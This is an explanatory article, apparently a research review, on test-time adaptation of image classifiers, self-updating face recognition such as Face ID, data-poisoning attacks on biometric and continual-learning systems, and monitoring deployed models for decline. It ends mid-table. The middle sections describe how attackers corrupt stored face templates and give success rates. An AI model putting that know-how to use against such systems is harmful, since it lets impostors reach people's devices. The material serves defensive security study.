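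CoTTA failed on the first pass because of the order of the pictures. If most of a batch shows deer, the recalculated averages mostly reflect the features of deer, so the normalisation layers subtract much of what identifies them. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10-C. Recalculating the averages and spreads gave 78.4% accuracy with shuffled pictures, 26.6% when pictures of the same class arrived together, and 27.8% with one picture per batch. The unchanged model scored about 57% in all three cases. People often take ten photos of the same dog in a row, so this is a serious problem for a photo app.

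### Resetting the model or freezing the teacher

Sójka and colleagues tried a simpler remedy than PeTTA's. They never updated the teacher, so its mistakes couldn't build up. The student could still improve because it learned to give the same answers for altered copies of a picture.

They repeated the usual tests 20 times and used Press and colleagues' long stream. In most tests, negative flips relative to the original model increased over time with averaged teachers but stayed level with frozen ones. On the long stream, freezing the teacher raised CoTTA's accuracy from 8.3% to 26.3%, above the unchanged model's 16.8%. But recalculating averages and spreads alone gave 27.3%, and RDumb scored 37.0%.

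Freezing the teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On 20 passes through ImageNet-C, ordinary CoTTA reached 52.8%, compared with 35.4% when its teacher was frozen. Resetting held RDumb to 41.7%, 11 points below CoTTA, the best method on that stream. But CoTTA's collapse on the other stream could not have been predicted from its success on this one.

The evidence on PeTTA conflicts. Hoang and colleagues report about 36% accuracy on the long stream, whereas Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, below the unchanged model's accuracy. The unchanged models scored almost the same in both studies, so differences in settings or code probably explain the gap. Hoang and colleagues also found that PeTTA beat RDumb, but they reset RDumb after every 1,000 pictures instead of every 1,000 batches. RDumb therefore had only about 16 batches to adapt between resets, far fewer than the 200 it needs.

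### Asking users only "right or wrong?"

A few human answers can help to keep adaptation on course. Lee and colleagues propose a method called BiTTA, in which a user says only whether the model's label is right. For each batch of 64 pictures, it works as follows:

1. The model recalculates its averages and spreads, then labels each picture normally and again four times with random parts of the network switched off.
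2. The app asks the user about the three pictures where the model's label got the least support from those four runs.
3. Training raises the probability of labels the user called right and lowers the probability of those the user called wrong.
4. Among the other pictures, it reinforces the model's label only where the normal prediction matches the average of the four runs.

The loss combines the three kinds of example:

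$$L=-\alpha\,\overline{\ln p}_{\text{right}}+\alpha\,\overline{\ln p}_{\text{wrong}}-\beta\,\overline{\ln p}_{\text{agree}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the label the model gave, and each bar denotes an average. The constants *α* and *β* set how much the user's answers count compared with the model's own.

On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 57.2% for the unchanged model to 87.2%. Most of that gain came from the part of the method that needs no answers from users, which reached 82.6% alone. Learning only from the answers gave 58.9%. Over 150,000 pictures, the app would ask about 7,000 questions, and the extra 4.6 points amount to nearly 7,000 more correct labels, or about one error avoided per answer. That may be worth the effort in a hospital but hardly in a holiday album.

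With BiTTA, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 14.4% to 36.6%. A rival method given the same number of answers reached 36.0%, so BiTTA's design mattered less there. Human feedback alone doesn't prevent collapse, since Tent's accuracy fell to 0.9% even with the answers.

BiTTA also did better than a method that received three full labels per batch, but the two methods differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that being told a prediction is wrong is as useful as being given the correct label. The advantage of yes/no questions is that people can answer them quickly.

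A program looked up the answers in place of real users, and in the main tests the answers were always correct. BiTTA kept its lead over the method with full labels when the researchers reversed some answers at random. But real users tend to accept wrong labels, as in the bird experiment, and the pictures BiTTA selects for feedback are the ones likely to be hard. BiTTA took about 4 seconds per batch on a graphics card, compared with 0.2 for the unchanged model, and used four times as much memory. The CIFAR-10-C test was a fiftieth as long as one of Press and colleagues' runs, so it can't rule out a later collapse.

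### Do newer pretrained models still need this?

Newer networks seem to gain less from adaptation. Sójka and colleagues tested three of them on 20 passes through ImageNet-C, using four methods, each with an averaged and a frozen teacher. At best, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 43.5% for a vision transformer (ViT), from 28.3% to 30.9% for Swin and from 29.1% to 33.4% for ConvNeXt. These are optimistic estimates, because the researchers chose the learning rates using the correct labels, which an operator wouldn't have. The three networks lack normalisation layers that take their averages from the batch, so they can't get the easiest improvement.

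Resetting helped the ViT more in Press and colleagues' test, raising its accuracy from 42.0% to 50.2% at medium difficulty. But at the hardest level, RDumb scored 8.0% with Swin, below the unchanged model's 9.3%. A reset limits how long a bad adaptation lasts, but the model can still get worse between resets.

Large models that match pictures with text can collapse too. *CAMA* (2026) tracked CLIP, one such model, as Tent adapted it to noisy pictures. The embeddings of different pictures became more alike, the model assigned a growing share of them to one class, and accuracy fell. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to a bias that such models have from the start. They score some classes slightly too high, and adaptation amplifies this bias until the model collapses.

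Both papers propose remedies. *Local Margin Restoration* adjusts the training for each class based on how many pseudo-labels that class has already received. *CAMA* counteracts the crowding of embeddings, and it beat the strongest competing method by 5.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 2.5% on ImageNet-C. The strongest competing method differed between the benchmarks, which makes it hard for an operator to choose a method in advance.

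### When adaptation is worth the risk

Adaptation without labels is most useful when the pictures suddenly look different, the model still gets many of them right, and each batch contains a mix of classes. If the network has suitable normalisation layers, recalculating their averages and spreads is the safest method to try first. This makes no lasting change to the weights, so errors can't accumulate, and it still outperformed the unchanged model over 7.5 million pictures. A model that is mostly wrong, or that receives long runs of similar pictures, is better left unchanged until someone can supply labels.

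If the weights do change, regular resets are a sensible precaution, but they erase useful learning as well as errors. With RDumb's settings, the model may be readapting for a fifth of the time. A photo that got the right label just before a reset may get the wrong one just after. A reset also erases anything the model has learned from users' answers, unless the app has stored those answers and trains on them again.

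A wildlife camera or photo library rarely needs to adapt within seconds, so its operator can train the classifier separately on unlabelled pictures and test the result before anyone uses it. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) trained SigLIP2, a recent pretrained model, this way on wildlife photos unlike those in its labelled training set. The model's F1 score rose from 11.3 to 16.9, and to 21.4 when the training also used information recorded with the photos.

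## Can the wrong person teach the classifier?

Yes, and face unlock is the best-documented example, because Apple has outlined how Face ID learns. Like test-time adaptation, Face ID learns from unlabelled pictures. It treats a face as the owner's if the face matches, or if someone types the passcode right after a failed match. If the face is somebody else's, the phone may learn to accept the wrong person.

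### How Face ID updates itself

When the owner sets up Face ID, an infrared camera captures the face in various poses. A neural network turns the captures into what Apple calls mathematical representations, which play the same role as stored embeddings. At each attempt to unlock the phone, the network computes a new representation and the phone compares it with the stored ones. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two situations in which the phone may add to its stored data:

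1. *After a successful match*, the phone may keep the new representation if its quality is good enough. It uses it for a limited number of further matches, then deletes it.
2. *After a near miss*, the phone may learn from a passcode. If the match failed but its quality was above a certain threshold, and the user enters the passcode immediately, the phone captures the face again and adds the new representation. It deletes this after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching against it.

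The passcode rule is meant for sudden changes. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the example of shaving off a full beard.

Both rules resemble adding a prototype to a memory, and Apple mentions no change to the network. Because the phone adds to the owner's data, learning a wrong face shouldn't lock the owner out. But Apple doesn't publish the threshold or the number of matches, so outsiders can't work out how long the phone would keep a wrong face. Apple also doesn't say whether a match with an added representation can trigger the first rule. If it can, someone whose face the phone has wrongly learned might keep renewing their access by unlocking the phone.

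The published rules have hardly changed since the iPhone X, the first phone with Face ID. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) said that the phone discarded data from a near miss after a finite number of unlocks "and" if the user stopped matching against it. The current guide says "or", refers to matches instead of unlocks, and adds that resetting Face ID deletes the data. The new wording may only describe the same behaviour more clearly. The January 2026 edition of the full guide, Apple (2026), has the same text as the current web page. Apple's *Document revision history* lists no later edition, although TidBITS's *What’s New in Apple’s Platform Security Guide* mentions a small update in March.

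According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the iris scanner in its Vision Pro headset also updates the stored data after every successful login, and the fingerprint sensor keeps adding to its map of the finger.

### The brothers who entered the passcode

In early November 2017, just after the iPhone X went on sale, a video on Reddit showed two brothers unlocking the same phone. One had set up Face ID. The phone rejected the other at first, but unlocked once he put on black-rimmed glasses.

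The brothers then posted a second video with more of the story. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) and BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* both report that Face ID began to accept the second brother only after the brothers had entered the passcode several times following failed attempts.

This fits the passcode rule well. The brothers looked alike enough for a near miss, and each passcode entry could have led the phone to store the second brother's face. But the explanation relies on the brothers' account, and Apple warns that siblings who look alike are more likely to cause false matches anyway. A proper test would have been to reset Face ID and have the second brother try again, with and without the glasses, while nobody entered the passcode.

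iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* (2017) argued that the brothers had trained the phone rather than fooled it, and that this hardly mattered. Anyone who knows the passcode can already do more than Face ID allows, including resetting Face ID.

That is true only while the person is allowed to use the phone. Suppose a woman gives her passcode to a sister who looks like her, then changes it a month later. The sister can no longer unlock the phone with the passcode, but her face might still unlock it until the added data expire or the owner resets Face ID. Apple's guide doesn't list changing the passcode among the events that delete a learned face.

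A correct passcode proves that someone has permission to open the phone, but it is an unreliable training label because it doesn't prove whose face the camera saw. Unlike people who misidentify snakes or birds, the brothers typed the right code and mislabelled nothing. Asking for a code before every update wouldn't solve the problem, because a relative who knows the code can enter it too. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) reports that Microsoft's Windows Hello used this approach.

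### The ten-year-old who didn't need one

A second video from the same month showed a ten-year-old boy unlocking his mother's iPhone X. Korosec (2017), in *Mom's iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old's Face*, quotes the father as saying that the parents had just set up their new phones when the boy picked up his mother's and "with just a glance got right in". The boy could then unlock it consistently, but he unlocked his father's phone only once.

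MacRumors reports that the parents said nobody had entered the passcode after a failed attempt. If so, the passcode rule played no part. Learning can't explain the first unlock, because the boy opened the phone on his first attempt. A false match is more likely. Apple says false matches are more common with children under 13, whose distinct facial features may not have fully developed. Its figure of less than one in a million is the chance of a false match with a random stranger, not with the owner's child or sibling.

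Face ID could have adjusted to the boy's face, though there is no evidence that it did. The first rule doesn't require a passcode, so the phone could have stored his face for a while after he unlocked it, which might have made later unlocks easier. MacRumors therefore went slightly too far in concluding that Face ID had never adjusted to his face.

At the suggestion of a *Wired* reporter, the mother registered her face with Face ID again, and the boy could no longer unlock the phone. A few hours later she registered it once more, in the same indoor lighting as the first time, and he could. This suggests that the original setup mattered more than anything the phone learned afterwards, although there were only two trials.

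### Deliberate attacks on stored faces

In security research, "poisoning" means giving a model training data meant to make it go wrong. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) showed that this could work against a simple self-updating face recognition system. The system stored one average per person, calculated from ten photos, and updated it whenever a new photo was similar enough.

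They compared two kinds of update. One kept every earlier photo in the average, so each new photo counted for less than the one before. The other gave every new photo the same influence, so the system adapted faster. The minimum number of malicious photos needed to replace one person's average with another's is

$$N_{\text{same influence}}=n\,\frac{d}{r},\qquad N_{\text{shrinking influence}}=n\left(e^{d/r}-1\right)$$

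Here *n* is the number of photos in the original average, *d* is the distance between the two people's averages, and *r* is the furthest a photo can be from the current average and still change it. If all photos have equal influence, one photo moves the average by at most *r*/*n*. If *n* is 10 and *d* is three times *r*, an attacker needs at least 30 photos to corrupt the fast system and 191 to corrupt the slow one. A system that keeps up better with an ageing face is also easier to corrupt.

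The researchers tested this on webcam photos of 40 people, trying every pairing of attacker and victim. Against the fast system, the attacker's chance of getting in as the victim rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after five malicious photos, and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. After five photos, the victims could still get in about as often as before, so they would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

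The test favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the system and could fool the camera with printed pictures. The owner never used the system during the attack, and the recognition method was poor even by the standards of the time. But the results also show the limits of a similarity threshold, because the attack worked even though the researchers had set the threshold so strictly that, for most people, ordinary photos never triggered an update.

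In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013), Biggio, Didaci and colleagues later extended the attack to systems with several stored templates per person and to attackers who knew less. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues used a single altered image to undermine a system based on a modern neural network, but their attacker could put that image straight into the training data.

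Lovisotto and colleagues assumed a more realistic attacker, who could stand in front of the camera but not tamper with the device, and had just one photo of the owner. They simulated 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim with photos from a public collection, and counted an attack as successful if the system afterwards accepted more than half of the attacker's unaltered photos. The table shows the success rates against one network, FaceNet, when the attacker knew which network the system used.

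| How the system compares a new face | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of all stored photos | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With an average that favours recent photos | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the nearest stored photo | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| With the nearest stored photo, favouring recent ones | 86% | 97% | 97% |

A system that looks for the nearest stored photo is the most vulnerable, because a single stored photo can decide the result. The system also kept accepting the owner almost as often as before, since it added the attacker's photos without removing the owner's.

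If the attacker had to prepare on a different network from the one in the system, only 5% to 30% of attacks succeeded after ten attempts, depending on the networks and the method of comparison.

These figures are not estimates for an iPhone. Lovisotto and colleagues altered ordinary photos on a computer, whereas Face ID also measures depth and uses a separate network to detect masks and pictures. Their simulated systems kept every accepted photo permanently. They compare this to Face ID, but Apple's guide says that the data Face ID adds expire.

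### Spotting an attack on a face template

One early defence discards a series of updates if they quickly push the stored average too far from where it was. Another checks whether the system is rejecting the owner more often. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a new beard can also move a person's embeddings a long way in one direction, so the first defence may block legitimate updates. The second fails if the owner can still get in, as in the researchers' attack.

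One proposed defence measures the direction of each update from the owner's average. Malicious updates have to keep moving towards the attacker's face, while genuine ones usually vary more in direction. The defence calculates the cosine similarity between two consecutive directions and raises an alarm if it is too high.

The defence missed 5% to 8% of malicious updates, depending on the network, when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged the same share of honest ones. Both error rates were 11% to 15% when the owner wore glasses or sunglasses, which also shift the embeddings in a consistent direction. The defence detected more than 99% of attacks by the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photos.

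Those results are for a system that compares faces with an average. The defence needs two updates before it can raise an alarm. In a system that compares faces with the nearest photo, 40% of attacks succeeded after one update, so the alarm would come too late for those attacks. The attacks in the test were also not designed to avoid detection. The defence might have detected the second brother, because his face would have shifted the stored data in the same direction each time, but it could just as easily have raised a false alarm over an owner wearing new sunglasses.

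### When anyone can give feedback

When a photo app learns from the public, attackers are a few users among many, and the damage they can do depends partly on how reliable the other users are. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) simulated search systems that learn from clicks. If honest users sometimes clicked on irrelevant results, 20% of users acting maliciously could do significant harm, but it took more attackers if honest users made no mistakes. Trust scores like Pl@ntNet's can limit the influence of newcomers, but someone could earn a high score with correct identifications and then submit false ones.

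Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated an upper limit on the harm. They assumed that each new example has a fixed chance *ε* of coming from an attacker, who can watch the model change and respond. For a simple two-class classifier, the update is

$$w \leftarrow (1-\sigma\eta)\,w+\eta\,y\,x$$

The label *y* is 1 or −1, and the picture's features *x* form a vector of length at most 1. The last term drops out if the classifier already gets the example right by a wide enough margin. The constant *σ* shrinks the weights a little at every step, so old examples gradually lose influence.

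In the long run, the attacker's examples directly contribute at most *ε*/*σ* to the weights on average. With *ε* = 0.02 and *σ* = 0.01, this limit is 2, while the weights as a whole can reach a length of 100. Doubling *σ* halves the limit but also halves the most that honest examples can add. The full proof is more complicated because malicious examples also affect which honest ones change the model.

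The team tested their limit on pairs of classes from three standard image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the examples malicious. None of the attacks they tried did more harm than the limit. The calculation doesn't cover training a whole deep network, but it could apply to training only the last layer while the rest of the network stays frozen, which the team tested on text.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that, with a defence that checks successive training tasks, learning still converges if the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total. For example, an attacker might corrupt 10 of the first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who corrupts a steady 5% of tasks, so it doesn't cover an app with a constant share of malicious users.

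### Corrupting one batch

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied an attacker who controls one batch of training pictures but knows nothing about the model or the other batches. The attacker could be a company that supplies some of an operator's data. The attacker damages the pictures, for example by blurring them, but leaves the labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the damage.

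In one test, a network learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes in five stages of two classes each. The researchers damaged all the pictures of one class in the third stage. The table compares retraining on all the data with training on one stage at a time, using distillation and no stored pictures.

| Training | Earlier classes | Attacked stage | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage at a time, no attack | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
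| One stage at a time, attack | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |
| All data, no attack | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| All data, attack | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |

Retraining on all the data confined the damage to the attacked stage. When the network was trained on one stage at a time, the attack also lowered accuracy on classes learned before and after that stage. Storing clean old pictures for replay reduces the damage for the same reason it reduces forgetting.

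The attacker needs to control almost all the pictures in the chosen classes. In a test on CIFAR-100, damaging 80% of those pictures did much less harm than damaging all of them. That makes the attack unlikely in a popular app where thousands of people photograph the same species, but more plausible for a rare class whose pictures all come from one source. The operator may not notice the attack, because test pictures taken from the same batch are damaged too and accuracy on them looks reasonable.

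Pawlak and colleagues suggest saving the model before each stage, measuring how much its internal activity changes during training, and restoring the saved version if the change is unusually large. This caught 80% of attacks that damaged every class in a stage and 60% of those that damaged half the classes. In their test collection, 8% of the stages were poisoned. For attacks on every class, the overall accuracy was 92.3%, which implies 64 correct alarms and about 61 false ones per 1,000 stages. If attacks were rarer, most alarms would be false, and each false alarm would make the operator throw away a clean batch or check it by hand.

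## How can an operator tell that updates are making the model worse?

The most direct way is to run the old and new versions on the same pictures and compare their answers with labels from people who saw neither version's output. Labels that users accepted from the classifier are a poor substitute, because they contain its mistakes. Some methods need no labels, but they are better at detecting a change than at showing whether an update did harm.

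### Why accepted labels make a bad test

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photos right. Users correct 40 of the 100 mistakes and accept the other 60. If the operator treats the resulting labels as true, the classifier agrees with 960 of them and seems to be 96% accurate, when its real accuracy is 90%.

Now suppose the next version keeps all 900 right answers and fixes 30 of the mistakes that users had accepted. Its true accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but its score falls from 96% to 93% because it disagrees with 30 wrong labels that the old version matched.

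The operator therefore needs a reference test set, labelled by people who haven't seen the model's suggestions. Those people also need to work from the images rather than from written reports about them. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), annotators labelled 650 chest X-rays. Those who looked at the images concluded that 136 showed fluid around the lungs, while two people working from the written reports found it in 92 and 93. A classifier that spots fluid the report left out would be marked wrong on a test set built from reports.

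A reference set also becomes outdated. Suppose a hospital's classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the reference set has 90 men and 10 women, the same proportions as the hospital's patients. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the rate measured on the old reference set is still 9.2%. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* to argue that operators should update their samples when their patients change.

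Testing an updated model only on recent pictures would hide any forgetting of the old ones. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) studied factory cameras that inspect glass bottles and the printing on popsicle sticks, and checked each updated model on a mixture of original and recent pictures. Reporting the two scores separately is safer, because a gain on recent pictures can cancel out a loss on old ones in the average.

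### Is the difference larger than chance?

A test on a limited number of pictures gives only an estimate of accuracy. For a measured accuracy *a* on *n* randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 pictures and 90% accuracy, the margin is about 1.9 points either way. Halving it takes four times as many pictures.

Using the same pictures for both versions makes the comparison more precise. In the earlier example of an update from 90% to 92%, the new version fixed 50 errors and caused 30 negative flips. If the operator had tested each version on a different 1,000 pictures, the margin on the difference would be 2.5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. On the same pictures, with *f* flips and *g* fixes, the margin is

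$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{f+g-\frac{(g-f)^2}{n}}$$

This gives about 1.7 points, so the two-point gain is probably real. The operator also needs labels only for the pictures on which the two versions disagree, because a picture that gets the same answer from both can't be a flip or a fix. Labeling only those pictures shows the change in accuracy but not the accuracy itself, and it misses every error the two versions share.

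A model's accuracy also varies by chance with the photos chosen for training. In early 2024, iNaturalist trained two models on the same list of species but different batches of photos. iNaturalist uses at most 1,000 photos per species, so the selection for the western honey bee, which has more than 400,000 observations, changes every month. On the same test photos, 1,000 from each group of species, the two models' accuracy differed by less than about 2%. The staff concluded that they should be suspicious of any apparent improvement smaller than that.

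One pair of models is too few to show how much training runs usually vary, and some of the difference may also come from the test. If each of two equally good models gets 40 photos right that the other gets wrong, the margin for a group of 1,000 is still 1.7 points. An average over many groups uses more photos, so a one-point drop in that average could be real even though it falls within iNaturalist's 2%.

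iNaturalist began publishing accuracy estimates with version 2.12, according to its *New Computer Vision Model (v2.12) with 1,983 new taxa*. Three later releases in 2024 came with these averages:

| New version | Accuracy | Previous version, tested alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.13 | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| 2.14 | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| 2.16 | 90.7% | 90.6% |

The first row comes from iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.13) with 1,656 new taxa* and the second from loarie's (2024) *We passed 90,000 species in the Computer Vision Model (v2.14)!*. The same model, version 2.13, scored 88.2% at its own release and 89.1% at the next. The most likely reason is that the test photos were different.

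The three side-by-side comparisons account for only 0.3 points of the 2.6-point rise in iNaturalist's published accuracy figures from version 2.12 to 2.16. Another 0.9 points came from retesting version 2.13, and the remaining 1.4 points combine the effects of the change from version 2.14 to 2.15 and a change of test photos. Holding accuracy steady is still an achievement, since iNaturalist added thousands of species over the same period.

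iNaturalist made the same kind of comparison between version 2.27, released in January 2026, and version 2.26, but showed the results only in a chart. It released more models in May and July 2026. The July announcement gives no accuracy figure.

All these scores measure agreement with the iNaturalist community, not with an expert standard, as a post in the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* confirms. iNaturalist's largest audit found 95% of Research Grade labels correct. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a score of 90.7% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 85.7% to 95.7%, depending on how often the model repeats the community's errors. A difference of 0.1 points between versions is therefore almost no evidence of which one is better.

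### What an average can hide

When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, a chest X-ray classifier's average scores changed by less than 3%, but its scores for individual diseases changed more. Some measures also fail to detect certain faults. In the hospital simulation, AUC stayed flat while false alarms multiplied.

Operators therefore need results by subgroup, chosen to match the likely problem. In *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so*, a user complained that suggestions had become worse for poor photos. Another participant replied that iNaturalist's published accuracy for birds had, if anything, risen between June and November 2025. Both could be right, because accuracy across all birds doesn't separate blurred photos from sharp ones. The second participant suggested testing by photo quality.

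Small subgroups produce false alarms. A participant in the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment* pointed out that iNaturalist's results by year looked excellent for 2015 and terrible for 2016, but were based on only 24 and 45 observations. At 90% accuracy, the margins of error would be roughly 12 and 9 points. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an operator tests 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has. The best way to check an apparent change is to test a fresh sample from that subgroup.

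Counts of negative flips need a baseline too, because two training runs on the same data also produce flips. The operator can retrain the old version with a different random start and count the flips. An update that causes many more flips than this baseline is worth investigating, especially if they cluster in one species or disease.

### Random audits by people

An audit checks a random sample of the classifier's answers in use. Audits matter most where people no longer see those answers routinely. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss systems that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find errors by comparing one reading with another, but these X-rays would have no second reading. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the system called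 normal. They think waiting for reports of harm is not enough, because people rarely report incidents with medical devices.

They report no results from such an audit, but a rough calculation shows how large it would have to be. Studies they cite found that systems set up for this task caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the system catches 99% of these and recognises half of the normal ones. It then labels 304 X-rays normal, including four that are abnormal.

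If radiologists reread a tenth of those 304, they have about a two in three chance of finding none of the four misses. Over 10,000 X-rays, they would reread about 304 and find four misses on average. If an update doubled the number of misses, they would find about eight, but they would also find eight or more about one time in 20 if the miss rate had not changed. A small audit can detect a severe decline, but detecting a modest one takes a long time when the system rarely errs.

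Radiologists should also not know which X-rays belong to the audit, or they may defer to the system. Mixing the audit X-rays into the ordinary worklist would conceal them. Nash and colleagues suggest mixed lists for another reason: radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

Where radiologists still write reports, software can help choose which cases to check. In an interview with Hall (*Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, 2026), the radiologist Nina Kottler described using language models to extract findings from reports and compare them with the AI's answers. A radiologist then checks some cases where the report and the AI agree and some where they disagree.

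Suppose they agree on 9,500 scans and disagree on 500, and a radiologist checks 200 of each. If the AI was wrong on 2 of the 200 agreements and 120 of the 200 disagreements, it made an estimated 95 + 300 = 395 errors in total. Checking only the disagreements would miss the 95. That figure is very uncertain, however, because 2 errors in 200 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%.

### Drift detectors that need no labels

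A drift detector compares recent pictures, or the model's answers to them, with an earlier sample. Kore and colleagues tested three on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. One turned each picture into a list of 512 numbers, another used the classifier's scores for 14 findings, and the third combined both. All three used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

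$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *k* is the similarity of two pictures, *x* stands for the earlier pictures and *y* for the recent ones, and a bar marks an average over pairs. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but only 0.7 between them, the result is 0.2. If the two sets have the same make-up, the result is close to zero. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the detector repeatedly splits all the pictures at random into two piles and counts how often the piles differ by at least as much.

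The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues take this as evidence that performance scores are a poor guide to data drift. It also means that a drift alarm is weak evidence that the classifier has become worse. The flat AUROC may itself be misleading, because software extracted the "correct" labels from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected those labels too.

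The detectors missed smaller changes. With 4,000 pictures in each set, the combined detector detected a change when the researchers replaced 5% of the recent sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% with patients aged 65 and over, or 40% with male patients, before it did so. With samples of 500, it never detected the added male patients. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

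Other tests had mixed results:

- *Large shifts are easier to detect.* *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated two months of monitoring with 100 images a day. The method detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays and a switch to another collection of X-rays.
- *A harmful shift can look minor.* *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks X-rays for the position of tubes leading to the stomach. Its AUC fell under every shift tested. The detector clearly flagged a change of X-ray machine manufacturer (*p* < 0.001), but a move to images from the emergency department was borderline (*p* = 0.05).
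- *Pooling hospitals can hide a change at one of them.* In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), separate detectors for each hospital beat a central one by 1.4% to 10.3% on F1 score. If positive results at one of ten equal hospitals jump from 20% to 40%, the pooled rate rises only to 22%.
- *Sometimes no detector gives a useful warning.* In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which did not use images, the share of a classifier's alarms that were right fell from 78% to below 70% without a reliable signal from any label-free monitor. Monitoring with labels worked if the labels arrived at once, but not if they took months or years.

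Frequent testing creates false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level will raise one about every 20 days even if nothing changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a hypothesis-testing problem for similar reasons. It mentions CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time. If a daily reading runs 0.3 above normal and the chart subtracts 0.1 from each day's deviation, the total grows by 0.2 a day and reaches an alarm limit of 1 after five days, even if no single day looks unusual.

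Drift detectors are least useful for finding damage from updates. An update doesn't change the incoming pictures, so a detector that monitors only the pictures can't detect the damage. A detector that monitors the model's answers may raise an alarm for any new version, including a better one, because the new version's scores differ from the old one's.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach is to estimate accuracy from the probability that the classifier gives each of its answers. If these probabilities were reliable, their average would equal the classifier's accuracy. For example, four photos with top probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75 would give an estimate of 85%.

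Neural networks are often overconfident, so the operator first has to correct the probabilities using labelled pictures. A common method is to divide all the raw scores by a constant *T*, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For example, with two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, dividing by *T* = 2 lowers the top probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The operator chooses the *T* that makes average confidence match accuracy on the labelled pictures, then uses the same *T* for unlabelled ones.

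Using one temperature for all classes can leave a classifier overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore correct each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. They tested this on artificially damaged CIFAR pictures and on photos of skin lesions from seven other collections. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true values, in percentage points.

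| What they estimated | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| AUC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases found) | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Precision (share of positive answers that are right) | 27.32 | 24.10 |

Estimates that are off by three points on average can show that a classifier fails badly at a new hospital, but not that an update made it one or two points worse. The estimates for precision are too poor to act on. Li and colleagues warn that the method requires labels to mean the same thing in both places and the patients to be similar. For more severe changes, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

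Updates can also change how confidence relates to accuracy. A collapsed model that is certain every photo shows a dog would appear 100% accurate if judged by its confidence. The operator has to correct the confidence scores again for every new version, using trusted labels that could also be used to test the model's accuracy directly.

Ranking models may be easier than estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models without labels from the new hospital, and its rankings had a correlation of up to 0.943 with the true order. Without ties, that means the best ranking only swapped two adjacent models. But successive versions of one classifier are usually close in quality, so such a ranking might swap them.

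### Was it the update or the world?

If accuracy has fallen, the operator can separate data drift from degradation through updating by testing both versions on both old and recent pictures. The figures here are invented:

| | Last year's pictures | This month's pictures |
|---|---|---|
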